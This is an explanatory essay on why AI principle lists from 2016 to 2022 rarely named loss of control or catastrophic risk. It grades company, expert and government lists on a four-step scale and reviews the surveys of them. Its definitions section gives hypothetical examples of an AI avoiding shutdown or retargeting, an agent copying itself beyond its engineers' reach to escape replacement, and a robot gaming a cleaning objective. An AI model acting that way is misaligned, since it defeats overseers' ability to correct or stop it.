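# Why corporate AI principle lists long omitted loss of control and catastrophic risk

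## What are AI principle lists, and what would it mean for one to cover catastrophic risk?

An AI principle list is a short public document that states the values or commitments meant to guide the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups have published hundreds of them, most since 2016. One of the best known comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted it in 2019 and updated it in 2024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* ranks it among the most influential policy tools in the field and gives its five headings:

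- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Most of these headings appear, in slightly different words, in nearly every other list of the period. Few lists from 2016 to 2022 include a sentence on the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, or that AI could contribute to deaths on a very large scale.

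### Who writes the lists, and for whom

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 AI ethics guidelines from around the world, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies wrote 19, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight, and non-profits and professional associations seven each. Twenty-seven of the documents addressed several audiences, and another 24 addressed people within the issuing organisation, such as employees or members. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of such lists, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set "every other day".

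Most of these texts are not legally binding. Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and noted that a company that breaks its own principles may lose some reputation, and that a professional body may restrict a member, but judged both sanctions weak. Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation uses ethical statements to look responsible or to delay binding rules. Voluntary texts can still influence later law. The European Union's AI Act is based in part on the work of an expert group that first wrote voluntary guidelines.

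The documents differ in who controls the wording. A company writes its own list and can revise or withdraw it at will. These lists are usually brief. Hagendorff counted 75 words in Microsoft's and 882 in Google's. Expert-group guidelines come from a committee, often drawn from academia, industry and civil society, and can be very long. Those of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group had 16,546 words in the version Hagendorff measured, and one edition of the guidelines from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, had 108,092. Governments negotiate and jointly adopt intergovernmental recommendations, such as the OECD's, which carry political weight but are not treaties.

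A frontier safety framework is different from all of these. In it, a developer of the most advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It is closer to an operating procedure than to a statement of values. Developers began publishing these frameworks only in 2023.

### The risks in question

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives an example from a standard textbook. Someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can collect the most dirt by endlessly dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The fault lies in the instruction, which should have been to keep the floor clean. Nobody is in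 danger, and the owner can switch the robot off.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines the engineers cannot reach when they try to replace it. Russell and his co-authors explain why this could happen without malice. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, because a system cannot complete its task once it is switched off. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task would therefore tend to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, it would tend to resist being given a new purpose or having its decision-making changed. They called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would lack this tendency.

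Definitions of loss of control still vary. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguished cases where a machine fails to run according to set rules or people's wishes from cases where people can no longer operate and manage it. Only the second is the danger that the lists left out, since the first would include even a jammed lift.

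Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen and then released it, the harm could be catastrophic even if the model followed the group's instructions throughout. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could recover. Humanity would not recover if an AI system far more capable than people took over the land, energy and materials they need to live.

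### A scale for reading a document

Many lists mention "safety" and "human oversight", but those words do not necessarily cover loss of control or catastrophic risk. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and found language on avoiding harm, a category that included safety, security, protection and precaution, in 60 of them. The harm these documents described was mainly discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. A company that promises safe AI may mean only that its delivery robot will not hit pedestrians. Researchers and advocates in the AI safety community work mainly on misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and they use "safety" to refer to these much larger dangers. The AI ethics community works mainly on bias, privacy, accountability and other harms of systems already in use, and its members more often mean those harms when they use the word.

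The meaning of "control" varies just as much. In their short-term agenda, Russell and colleagues discuss human control of vehicles and weapons, including how an automated car should hand the driving back to a person. In their long-term agenda, a section under the same heading discusses systems that would avoid shutdown. In a principle list, human oversight usually means that a person can review or override a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. That promise assumes the override works, which it does not in a loss of control.

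AI guidelines can mention safety and human oversight without discussing catastrophic risk, as Hagendorff's review of 21 guidelines shows. He found safety or cybersecurity in 15 of them and human oversight, control or auditing in 12. He reported that none discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. That count is too low, because his sample included the Asilomar principles of 2017, which mention existential risk, but the gap is still wide.

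A simple yes or no is therefore too coarse a verdict on a document. Four steps do better:

1. Silent. The text contains nothing about safety or human oversight.
2. General safety or oversight only. The text promises safe, secure or supervised systems and does not touch on loss of control or catastrophe.
3. Long-term or AGI concerns mentioned. The text refers to AGI, to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most fields) or to a possible catastrophe, but obliges nobody to do anything about the danger.
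4. Loss of control or catastrophe named, with a duty attached. The text identifies the danger and commits someone to act on it, for example by testing for it, planning against it or halting work.

Two invented sentences illustrate the steps. "Our AI products are safe and reliable, and customers can always ask for a human to review a decision" belongs at step 2, even if the company sincerely means it. "We will not release a model if our tests show that it can evade shutdown or help someone cause mass deaths" belongs at step 4. If the company expressed the same concern without the promise, the sentence would belong at step 3. A document belongs at the highest step that any of its passages reaches, and the OECD's five headings, read on their own, belong at step 2.

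The scale grades only a list's wording, not what its authors privately believed or how they later behaved. Length also affects the grade. A committee writing 100,000 words has many more chances to reach step 3 than a company writing 75, so a low grade is weaker evidence of deliberate omission when the list is very short.

### What was already public by 2016

The dates suggest that drafters at the large technology companies, at least, had probably encountered the idea that AI could escape human control before they wrote lists that omitted it. In July 2014 Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which reached a wide audience. Bostrom argued that an AI system much more capable than people would be difficult to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. His case rested partly on the claim that intelligence and goals are independent,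 so a highly capable system could have almost any aim, including a trivial or harmful one.

A panel of the main American association of AI researchers had also considered the idea in 2008 and 2009. According to Russell and colleagues, the panellists were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, but agreed that more research on unexpected behaviour would be valuable. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI later included "Loss of Control of AI systems" among its areas of study. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), an agenda for AI research, credits that study's 2014 framing paper to Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft.

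In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. On 11 January more than 70 researchers signed an open letter calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Thousands more signed later. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among the signatories Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, all three founders of DeepMind and the chief executive of Nvidia. Four days after the letter appeared, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research it recommended.

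The letter itself is mild. Its strongest line is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Both come up in the attached research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone had come across the argument, but not that they accepted it. Journalists focused on the more alarming subjects. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the letter as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", and Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC, The Telegraph and ten other outlets.

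Senior people at Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind were among the signatories, and all four companies later published principle lists. Ignorance cannot explain what those lists left out. There is less evidence that a Finnish bank and a Spanish telephone company, which also issued lists, knew about the subject, though anyone who followed the technology news that winter would have seen it.

### What an explanation has to fit

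Most AI principle lists published between 2016 and 2022 did not mention loss of control or catastrophe, or went no further than general safety and oversight. Some lists from the same years did include these risks, so the format did not rule them out. Official and company texts then changed in 2023, within a few months of one another. Any explanation of the omission has to fit these facts, and one that relies on a permanent feature of companies or committees also has to account for what was different that year.

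The change also varied by type of document. Technical and scientific texts now regularly cover loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing its risk, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, treats it as a continuing danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes avoiding existential risk from AGI as a common theme in major AI companies. Yet the nearest heading in the OECD's principles is still "robustness, security and safety", even after their 2024 update. A general change of opinion about the danger does not fully explain this difference, because it should have changed the headings of the older lists too.

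## Which risks did the lists of 2016 to 2022 name, and how often was catastrophe among them?

Most of the lists came out within about three years. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 documents on AI ethics and governance from 37 countries, and dated 129 of them to 2017 to 2019, including 61 to 2018 alone. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces the Boston-based AI Ethics Lab's tally of 117 documents. In that tally, research and professional organisations were among the first to publish, but by 2020 private companies had issued more documents than any other type of organisation.

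### What the companies wrote

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, set out ten rules for AI in the online magazine Slate in June 2016. Later that year several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which adopted a set of tenets. IBM published its first principles in January 2017. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and DeepMind's new Ethics & Society research unit followed that year. Microsoft, Google, Sony and the German software company SAP published lists in 2018, and IBM published two more.

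None of these eleven texts scores above 2 on the four-point scale. A text scores 1 if it doesn't mention safety or oversight, 2 if it mentions them only in general terms, 3 if it mentions AGI or catastrophe, and 4 if it names a danger and attaches a duty to it.

| List | Nearest matter to loss of control | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella's ten rules (2016) | People should be able to undo unintended harm | 2 |
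| Partnership on AI, tenets (2016) | AI research and technology should be robust and trustworthy | 2 |
| IBM, cognitive era principles (2017) | AI will not gain independent agency and should stay within human control | 2 |
| ITI, policy principles (2017) | Autonomous systems need safeguards so that people can control them | 2 |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society (2017) | None | 1 |
| Microsoft, AI principles (2018) | Systems should be reliable and safe | 2 |
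| Google, AI principles (2018) | Testing for safety, human direction and control, no technology likely to cause overall harm | 2 |
| IBM, trust and transparency principles (2018) | AI should augment human intelligence | 1, on its headings |
| IBM, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | None | 1 |
| SAP, guiding principles (2018) | Safety and quality standards | 2 |
| Sony, ethics guidelines (2018) | Safe products, protected against unauthorised access | 2 |

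Researchers who coded some of the same texts got similar results. Hagendorff recorded safety or cybersecurity in the lists of ITI, Microsoft, Google and the Partnership on AI, but human oversight only in those of ITI and Google. He recorded neither category in DeepMind's principles or IBM's *Everyday Ethics*. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) observed in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* that SAP wrote extensively about fairness, privacy, safety and collaboration but seemed to have missed AGI and superintelligence.

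IBM came closest to the subject in its 2017 text, where it dismissed it. Zeng and colleagues quote the company's view that "cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IBM emphasized systems that help people think and work better. The scale has no step for a denial, and since IBM did not mention AGI, superintelligence or catastrophe, the text stays at step 2.

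IBM's denial also answers a different argument from the one then in circulation. In the 2015 research agenda, a system might avoid shutdown merely to finish its task, which requires no consciousness. It doesn't require "independent agency" either, if IBM meant a will of its own. If IBM instead meant acting for long periods without supervision, it was treating a forecast about its industry's products as a premise. Either way, the denial shows that someone at IBM thought the idea worth rejecting in public, and most of the other lists contain no such evidence.

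Google's list, written after staff protested against a military contract, has the firmest commitments of the group. Google named applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies likely to cause overall harm. This is the kind of duty step 4 requires, but it addresses a different danger. A company can keep a promise not to build weapons by turning down the work. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, so a promise about that risk would have to cover testing or the conditions for stopping a project. Google could have included such a promise alongside its list of excluded applications.

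DeepMind's grade is the oddest, because all three of its founders had signed the 2015 letter. The company's principles describe how a research unit would conduct itself. Jobin and colleagues cite them for their aim of fairer and more equal societies, and for interdisciplinary work and closer work with the people AI affects. The grade reflects the text's narrow purpose and is poor evidence of how seriously DeepMind took the danger.

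Brevity explains the omission in only some of these texts, since a list can include the subject in less than a page. Microsoft's 75 words had little room for a discussion of superintelligence. But by Hagendorff's word counts, the OpenAI Charter has 441 words, the Asilomar principles 646 and the Beijing AI Principles 766, and all three deal with AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. Google's list is longer than any of these three, and the Partnership on AI's has 1,481 words, ITI's 2,272 and IBM's *Everyday Ethics* 4,488.

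### What the surveys counted

The surveys of these documents largely agree on the most common subjects. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. In Hagendorff's preprint, privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of 21 guidelines. Jessica Fjeld's team compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, fairness appeared in all of them, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94%, and safety and security in 81%.

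Fjeld's team also found "human control of technology" in 69% of its documents, but that heading covers ordinary human oversight, including a right to opt out of automated decisions, so it can't be used to count mentions of catastrophe. The same is true of the team's heading on long-term effects, under professional responsibility, which could cover anything from the future of humanity to how a hiring tool will perform in ten years.

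Some researchers did look for the subject directly. Zeng and colleagues gathered 27 proposals, thirteen from academic bodies and non-governmental organisations, four from governments and ten from industry. They defined ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence, and chose keywords for each by hand. They then extended the keyword lists using word vectors, which are numerical representations of words, learned here from a large body of news text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. For each keyword, they ranked other words by similarity and accepted them in order until they reached one with an obviously different meaning.

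A proposal counted as covering a topic if it used any of the resulting terms even once. Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of the proposals did not cover AGI or superintelligence even by this very lenient test, and only one of the 27 covered all ten topics. They recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence so that developers could prepare for the risks.

For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues read, instead of searching, 112 English-language texts from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 54, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations 32. The researchers scored each text on 25 topics, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive discussion. A single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, so short documents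 were not penalised. Two people coded every text separately and spent more than 40 hours settling their differences.

One of the 25 topics, "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential threats", was among the six that received the least attention. Schiff and colleagues report that authors who did raise it mostly argued that the danger was uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority. IBM's sentence was thus typical of the few documents that mentioned it. The other neglected topics included cultural sensitivity, psychological effects and misinformation. Misinformation was already a real problem between 2016 and 2019, so authors evidently left out some present dangers as well as future ones.

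Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 documents by the kind of danger that had prompted them. They put 47% in a short-term category, for problems such as discrimination and opacity in existing systems. Another 52% went into a mixed category, and 2% into a long-term category, for dangers such as misaligned AGI and existential risk from future systems. Elsewhere they give the long-term figure as 1.5%, which would be three documents.

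*Mapping AI Ethics*, by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, covers the largest of these samples, 436 charters and manifestos assembled from earlier surveys and inventories. A computer search found "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" in about 7% of them, or some 30 documents, and "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" or "bias" in 48%. The documents that mentioned AGI were not all about danger. The vocabulary typical of them concerned standards, morality and health, and the researchers found no distinct technical discussion in them.

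The 7% is the share of documents that use the word AGI for any purpose, while about 2% is the share concerned mainly with future AI. No survey directly measured how many documents discussed a catastrophe as a real possibility alongside other subjects. That share could lie between the two figures or somewhat above them, since a document in the mixed category might do so without using the word AGI.

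The surveys also cover the first half of the period better than the second. Zeng and colleagues published in 2018, Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019, and Schiff and colleagues included nothing from after July 2019. The evidence for 2020 to 2022 comes mainly from the two largest collections, and most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues gathered are from before 2020.

### Hagendorff's miscount

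In his preprint, Hagendorff made the strongest claim in this literature when he called the absence of "a malevolent AGI or existential threats" the most striking omission of all. The Asilomar principles disprove this claim, which fails even for a reader who takes "malevolent" strictly and sets aside texts about AI that does harm without malice.

The published version of 2020 covers 22 guidelines. In it, Hagendorff dropped the phrase about the most striking omission and listed AGI among the omissions that "can be justified", because he considered the technology purely speculative. He also made his factual claim less accurate by writing that AGI "is not discussed in the guidelines", without limiting this to malevolence or existential threats. Both samples included the OpenAI Charter, which is mainly about AGI, and the Beijing principles, which call for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

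Hagendorff's method helps to explain the slip. He compared the guidelines using a table that marked which issues each one discussed. The issues range from privacy to the hidden costs of labelling data and running computers, but they do not include AGI, so he never had to check each document for it. The OpenAI Charter received only four marks, the fewest of any document, because the table did not cover most of what the Charter discusses.

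His coding rules do not justify the claim either. He did not count isolated mentions of an issue, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. The OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles are among the shortest texts in the sample, so the exception should have applied to them.

The correct figure is at least three of the 21 guidelines, or four counting the 2016 draft of the IEEE's guidelines, which had a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. That is between one in seven and one in five. Hagendorff chose the documents for their prominence, and prominent documents may well have been more likely than obscure ones to raise the subject, which would explain why the share was lower in the larger surveys.

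The error has had some influence. Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of discussion of long-term risks, including AGI safety and existential risk, among Hagendorff's findings that motivated their own survey. This weaker claim is sound, because most of the guidelines he sampled, including all six from technology companies or their associations, did leave these risks out.

### What counting can miss

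Both main methods, searching for keywords and sorting passages into categories, can hide the very thing in question.

The results of a keyword search depend on the words each document uses. Zeng and colleagues started with only three terms for the topic, "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence", and assigned "controllability", "under control" and "human control" to safety. A principle that developers must be able to regain control of a system that resists them would therefore have counted as safety, the same category as a promise to test a delivery robot's brakes. IBM's sentence about independent agency contains none of the three starting terms.

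Keyword counts can also be too high, because they include documents that mention superintelligence only to call it science fiction. Given what Schiff and colleagues found about the tone of most such passages, a good part of Gornet and colleagues' 7% may consist of dismissals.

The choice of search terms can change a result severalfold. In Gornet and colleagues' collection, some form of "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of the documents. Their three chosen terms for the subject, which include "bias", give 48%. When they filtered the same collection with keywords taken from Jobin and colleagues, 78 documents, or 18%, remained for justice and fairness. Since the results vary this much for a subject as familiar as fairness, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figure for AGI.

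Human coders avoid some of these problems but run into others. In the study by Jobin and colleagues, one researcher tagged all the relevant text without a preset list of topics, attaching 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped those labels into themes, drawing on the ethics literature, and ended with eleven principles. Neither AGI nor loss of control is among the eleven, and no theme concerns control.

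The OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles, which did raise the subject, were both in the sample. In their review, Jobin and colleagues cite the Charter for benefits to humanity, for avoiding concentrations of power and conflicts of interest, and for industry standards. They cite the Asilomar principles for privacy, economic prosperity and the danger of deliberate misuse. These citations are accurate, but the review doesn't mention that both documents were written with much more capable AI in mind. Its discussion of harm covers rarer concerns in some detail, such as a loss of skills or of trust, but doesn't mention a loss of control.

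The mixed category that Corrêa and colleagues used is much too broad to measure how often documents named catastrophe. It includes existential risk, but also autonomous weapons, interference in elections, environmental sustainability, lost jobs and the need for new kinds of schooling. A government plan to retrain lorry drivers could therefore qualify without mentioning catastrophe. The 52% of documents in this category is at best a generous upper limit on the share that considered disaster alongside present harms.

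Coders also make simpler mistakes. Hagendorff left Google unmarked for accountability, although one of the headings in Google's list is "Be accountable to people." He may have decided that the passage under that heading was about human oversight, which he did mark for Google. Such judgments are defensible individually, but they mean that a gap in a table like this should be checked against the document.

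A more serious limitation of all the surveys is that researchers looked for AGI, superintelligence and existential threats, but not for catastrophic risk as a separate subject. A catastrophe need not involve any of those three. Researchers would have counted a warning about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen under misuse or security, along with warnings about spam and stolen passwords. The surveys are therefore good evidence that few lists discussed AGI, but they provide almost no evidence about whether lists discussed mass-casualty misuse. Any claim that the lists omitted such misuse has to rest on the wording of individual documents. Among the eleven company texts, the closest to a mention of it is Google's refusal to build weapons, which covers Google's own products, not what others might do with them.

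### Were companies quieter than everyone else?

Companies were probably quieter than other authors, though the difference is smaller than the record of their own lists might suggest.

The best numerical evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues. Academic institutions account for 66% of their long-term documents and non-profit organisations for 33%. If there were three such documents, two came from academic bodies, one from a non-profit and none from a company. Companies wrote 24% of the whole collection but 33% of the short-term documents, which deal only with present problems. About 31 of the 48 company documents (65%) were short-term, compared with about 63 of the 152 others (41%). The gap is large, but one researcher made all of these classifications, and a document could leave the short-term category by discussing jobs or the environment. Governments have more reason than companies to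 write about both, so their documents would leave the category more often even if neither group had considered catastrophe.

Companies also covered fewer topics. In the sample that Schiff and colleagues studied, the average company document touched on 12 of the 25 topics, compared with 15.5 for non-governmental organisations and 16.6 for the public sector. Company documents averaged 14 pages and the others around 40. A document that covers half of the possible topics is more likely to leave out any unpopular one than a document that covers two thirds, even if its author has no particular objection to that topic. Companies' omission of catastrophe is therefore partly explained by their narrower coverage, which also affected accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI.

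Hagendorff found only a small difference in breadth, with an average of 9.1 issues in guidelines from industry and 10.5 in those from science, partly because he classed both versions of the IEEE's very long guidelines as industry documents. Without them, the average for the remaining six industry documents, from ITI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google, IBM and the Partnership on AI, falls to 6.8.

Classification also affects the survey by Zeng and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. They counted the OpenAI Charter as an industry document, though they noted that OpenAI called itself a non-profit research company. They counted ITI and the Partnership on AI as non-governmental organisations, although companies dominated ITI and had founded the Partnership. Both choices make industry look more interested in AGI, and other organisations less interested, than a stricter division would. The differences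 they reported between types of author concern other topics. For instance, companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy.

Companies did use the language of safety. Corrêa and colleagues grouped reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into one principle, which companies named more often than any other, in 87.5% of their documents. Zeng and colleagues had complained in 2018 that many AI companies were not taking safety seriously. These findings can both be true, because a company's document could count toward the broader principle by discussing only dependable products and satisfied customers.

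None of the eleven company lists named loss of control or catastrophe as a danger to prepare for, and the one that came closest denied that the problem would arise. Outside the companies, a few academic, non-profit and professional bodies raised the subject, but the great majority of governments, associations and campaign groups did not. Motives specific to companies, such as protecting a brand or avoiding a lawsuit, can explain only part of this pattern, because most organizations without those motives left out the same risks.

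## Which early lists did name these risks, and who wrote them?

Five well-known texts from the same period did raise these risks: the IEEE's draft guidelines (December 2016), the Asilomar AI Principles (January 2017), a European Parliament resolution on robotics (February 2017), the OpenAI Charter (April 2018) and the Beijing AI Principles (May 2019). Their authors differed widely in how plainly they described the danger and in what action they called for. Members of the European Parliament removed most of the resolution's warning before the final vote.

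### The vote at Asilomar

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain the plainest language of the five lists. The Future of Life Institute drew them up around a conference in California, and the last five of the 23 principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to "their expected impact". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

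Two of these principles attach a duty to a named danger, so the list reaches step 4 of the scale, but only just. It doesn't specify who must do the planning. The size of the duty also depends on the reader's estimate of the risk, since "expected impact" normally means the scale of a harm multiplied by its probability. In a world of eight billion people, someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred would expect 80 million deaths, yet could sign the same list as someone who put it at one in a billion and expected eight.

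The Future of Life Institute's staff listed the views they found in published reports on AI and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the people they had invited and revised the draft significantly. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The staff then asked everyone present how far they supported each version. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150, so a principle could make the final list even if about 15 people objected to it.

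Careful wording helped get the disputed items adopted. Principle 19 states that there is no consensus and recommends only that people "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though he thought the sentence hinted that superhuman AI was imminent and distracted from nearer problems such as lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville signed because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Weld did worry about catastrophic misuse. He told the institute that he worried much more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

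The guest list mattered at least as much as the wording of the principles. The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only", and its guests in 2017 included many people who worked on existential risk. CSER, the existential-risk centre in Cambridge, reported that its researchers and advisers "helped develop and agree" the principles. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gave a whole afternoon to superintelligence, and the sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. But the guests were not all like-minded. They also included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, both prominent in the AI ethics community, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and a director from Human Rights Watch.

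### A developer that set out to build AGI

OpenAI is the only AI developer among the five issuers, and it intended to build AGI. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quotes the Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter has no named authors. *Next Generation AI*, an online course on one of OpenAI's models, mentions feedback from inside and outside the organisation.

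In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also warned that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

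This is the most definite promise in the five texts because it identifies who must act and roughly when. The Asilomar principles had said only that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the promise has large gaps. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI also promised nothing about careless rivals, which are arguably more dangerous to race against.

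The Charter is also vague about what could go wrong. OpenAI wrote of safety and of harm to humanity without explaining misalignment or mentioning loss of control, catastrophe or extinction. The Charter falls between steps 3 and 4 because it sets a firm duty but describes the danger poorly.

For several years, OpenAI repeated its promise to step aside. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it wrote that it was willing to merge with a suitable organisation even if investors received nothing. It cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's 2026 principles no longer contain the promise.

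### One drafter in Beijing, one committee at the IEEE

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences probably had a large influence on the "Long-term Planning" principle in the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng was the lead drafter, according to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and had led the survey a year earlier that recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence. In 2023, Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

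The mildly worded clause states that research on the "potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged", and that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI remains beneficial. It doesn't specify the risks or who should encourage the research, so it belongs at step 3.

Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names as backers Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Large technology companies could therefore support a text that mentioned superintelligence, at least through a league and when the text required so little of them.

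The first draft of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* contained eight sections. The document's executive summary explains that a separate committee discussed each topic and offered "candidate recommendations". The fourth section, on the "Safety and Beneficence" of AGI and artificial superintelligence, ran to seven pages, according to the contents list published by the IEEE. Because each topic had its own committee, a member who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could work on data protection or law instead.

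The second draft, of December 2017, kept the section. According to the outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017), the section opened with technical problems that arise as systems become more capable and act more autonomously in more areas. The IEEE then invited public comments and posted them as received (IEEE, *EADv2 Feedback*). The first full edition, published in 2019, has no chapter on AGI or superintelligence. It is unclear whether the committee failed to finish its text or the editors decided not to include it.

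Even the drafts covered these risks separately from the high-level principles, the part that most resembles a company's list. IEEE's *General Principles* presents that short set of principles as an introduction and leaves "more granular issues" to the other committees. Busy readers of a very long document often read only the introduction, and they would have missed the chapter on AGI. The drafts reach step 3, because candidate recommendations don't commit anyone to anything.

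### The sentence the European Parliament cut

The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) contained the period's most explicit warning from an official source, but the warning never became official. In the recitals, or opening statements, Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for the Parliament's work on robotics law, wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species".

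In October 2016 members of the European Parliament proposed five amendments to that recital:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg wanted to delete all of it.
- Axel Voss wanted to keep the forecast about AI's abilities and cut the consequences.
- Angel Dzhambazki wanted to keep the consequences, but as something that could happen "at some future point" without close monitoring.
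- Notis Marias also wanted to keep them, and to write that AI might surpass people "to some degree".
- Delvaux wanted to replace the few decades with "a long-term perspective" and keep the rest.

None of them gave a reason. The committee's text of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), combines Delvaux's timescale with Voss's deletion. It says only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament adopted the same words on 16 February 2017 in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It voted 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The committee had therefore removed the clause about control and survival before most members voted.

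The committee also removed a promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and a remark about robots that might become self-aware, so it seems to have cut speculation of every kind, hopeful as well as frightening. Between the committee's report and the final text, members also dropped a recital about lost jobs and a possible tax on robots, but that dispute was about the near future.

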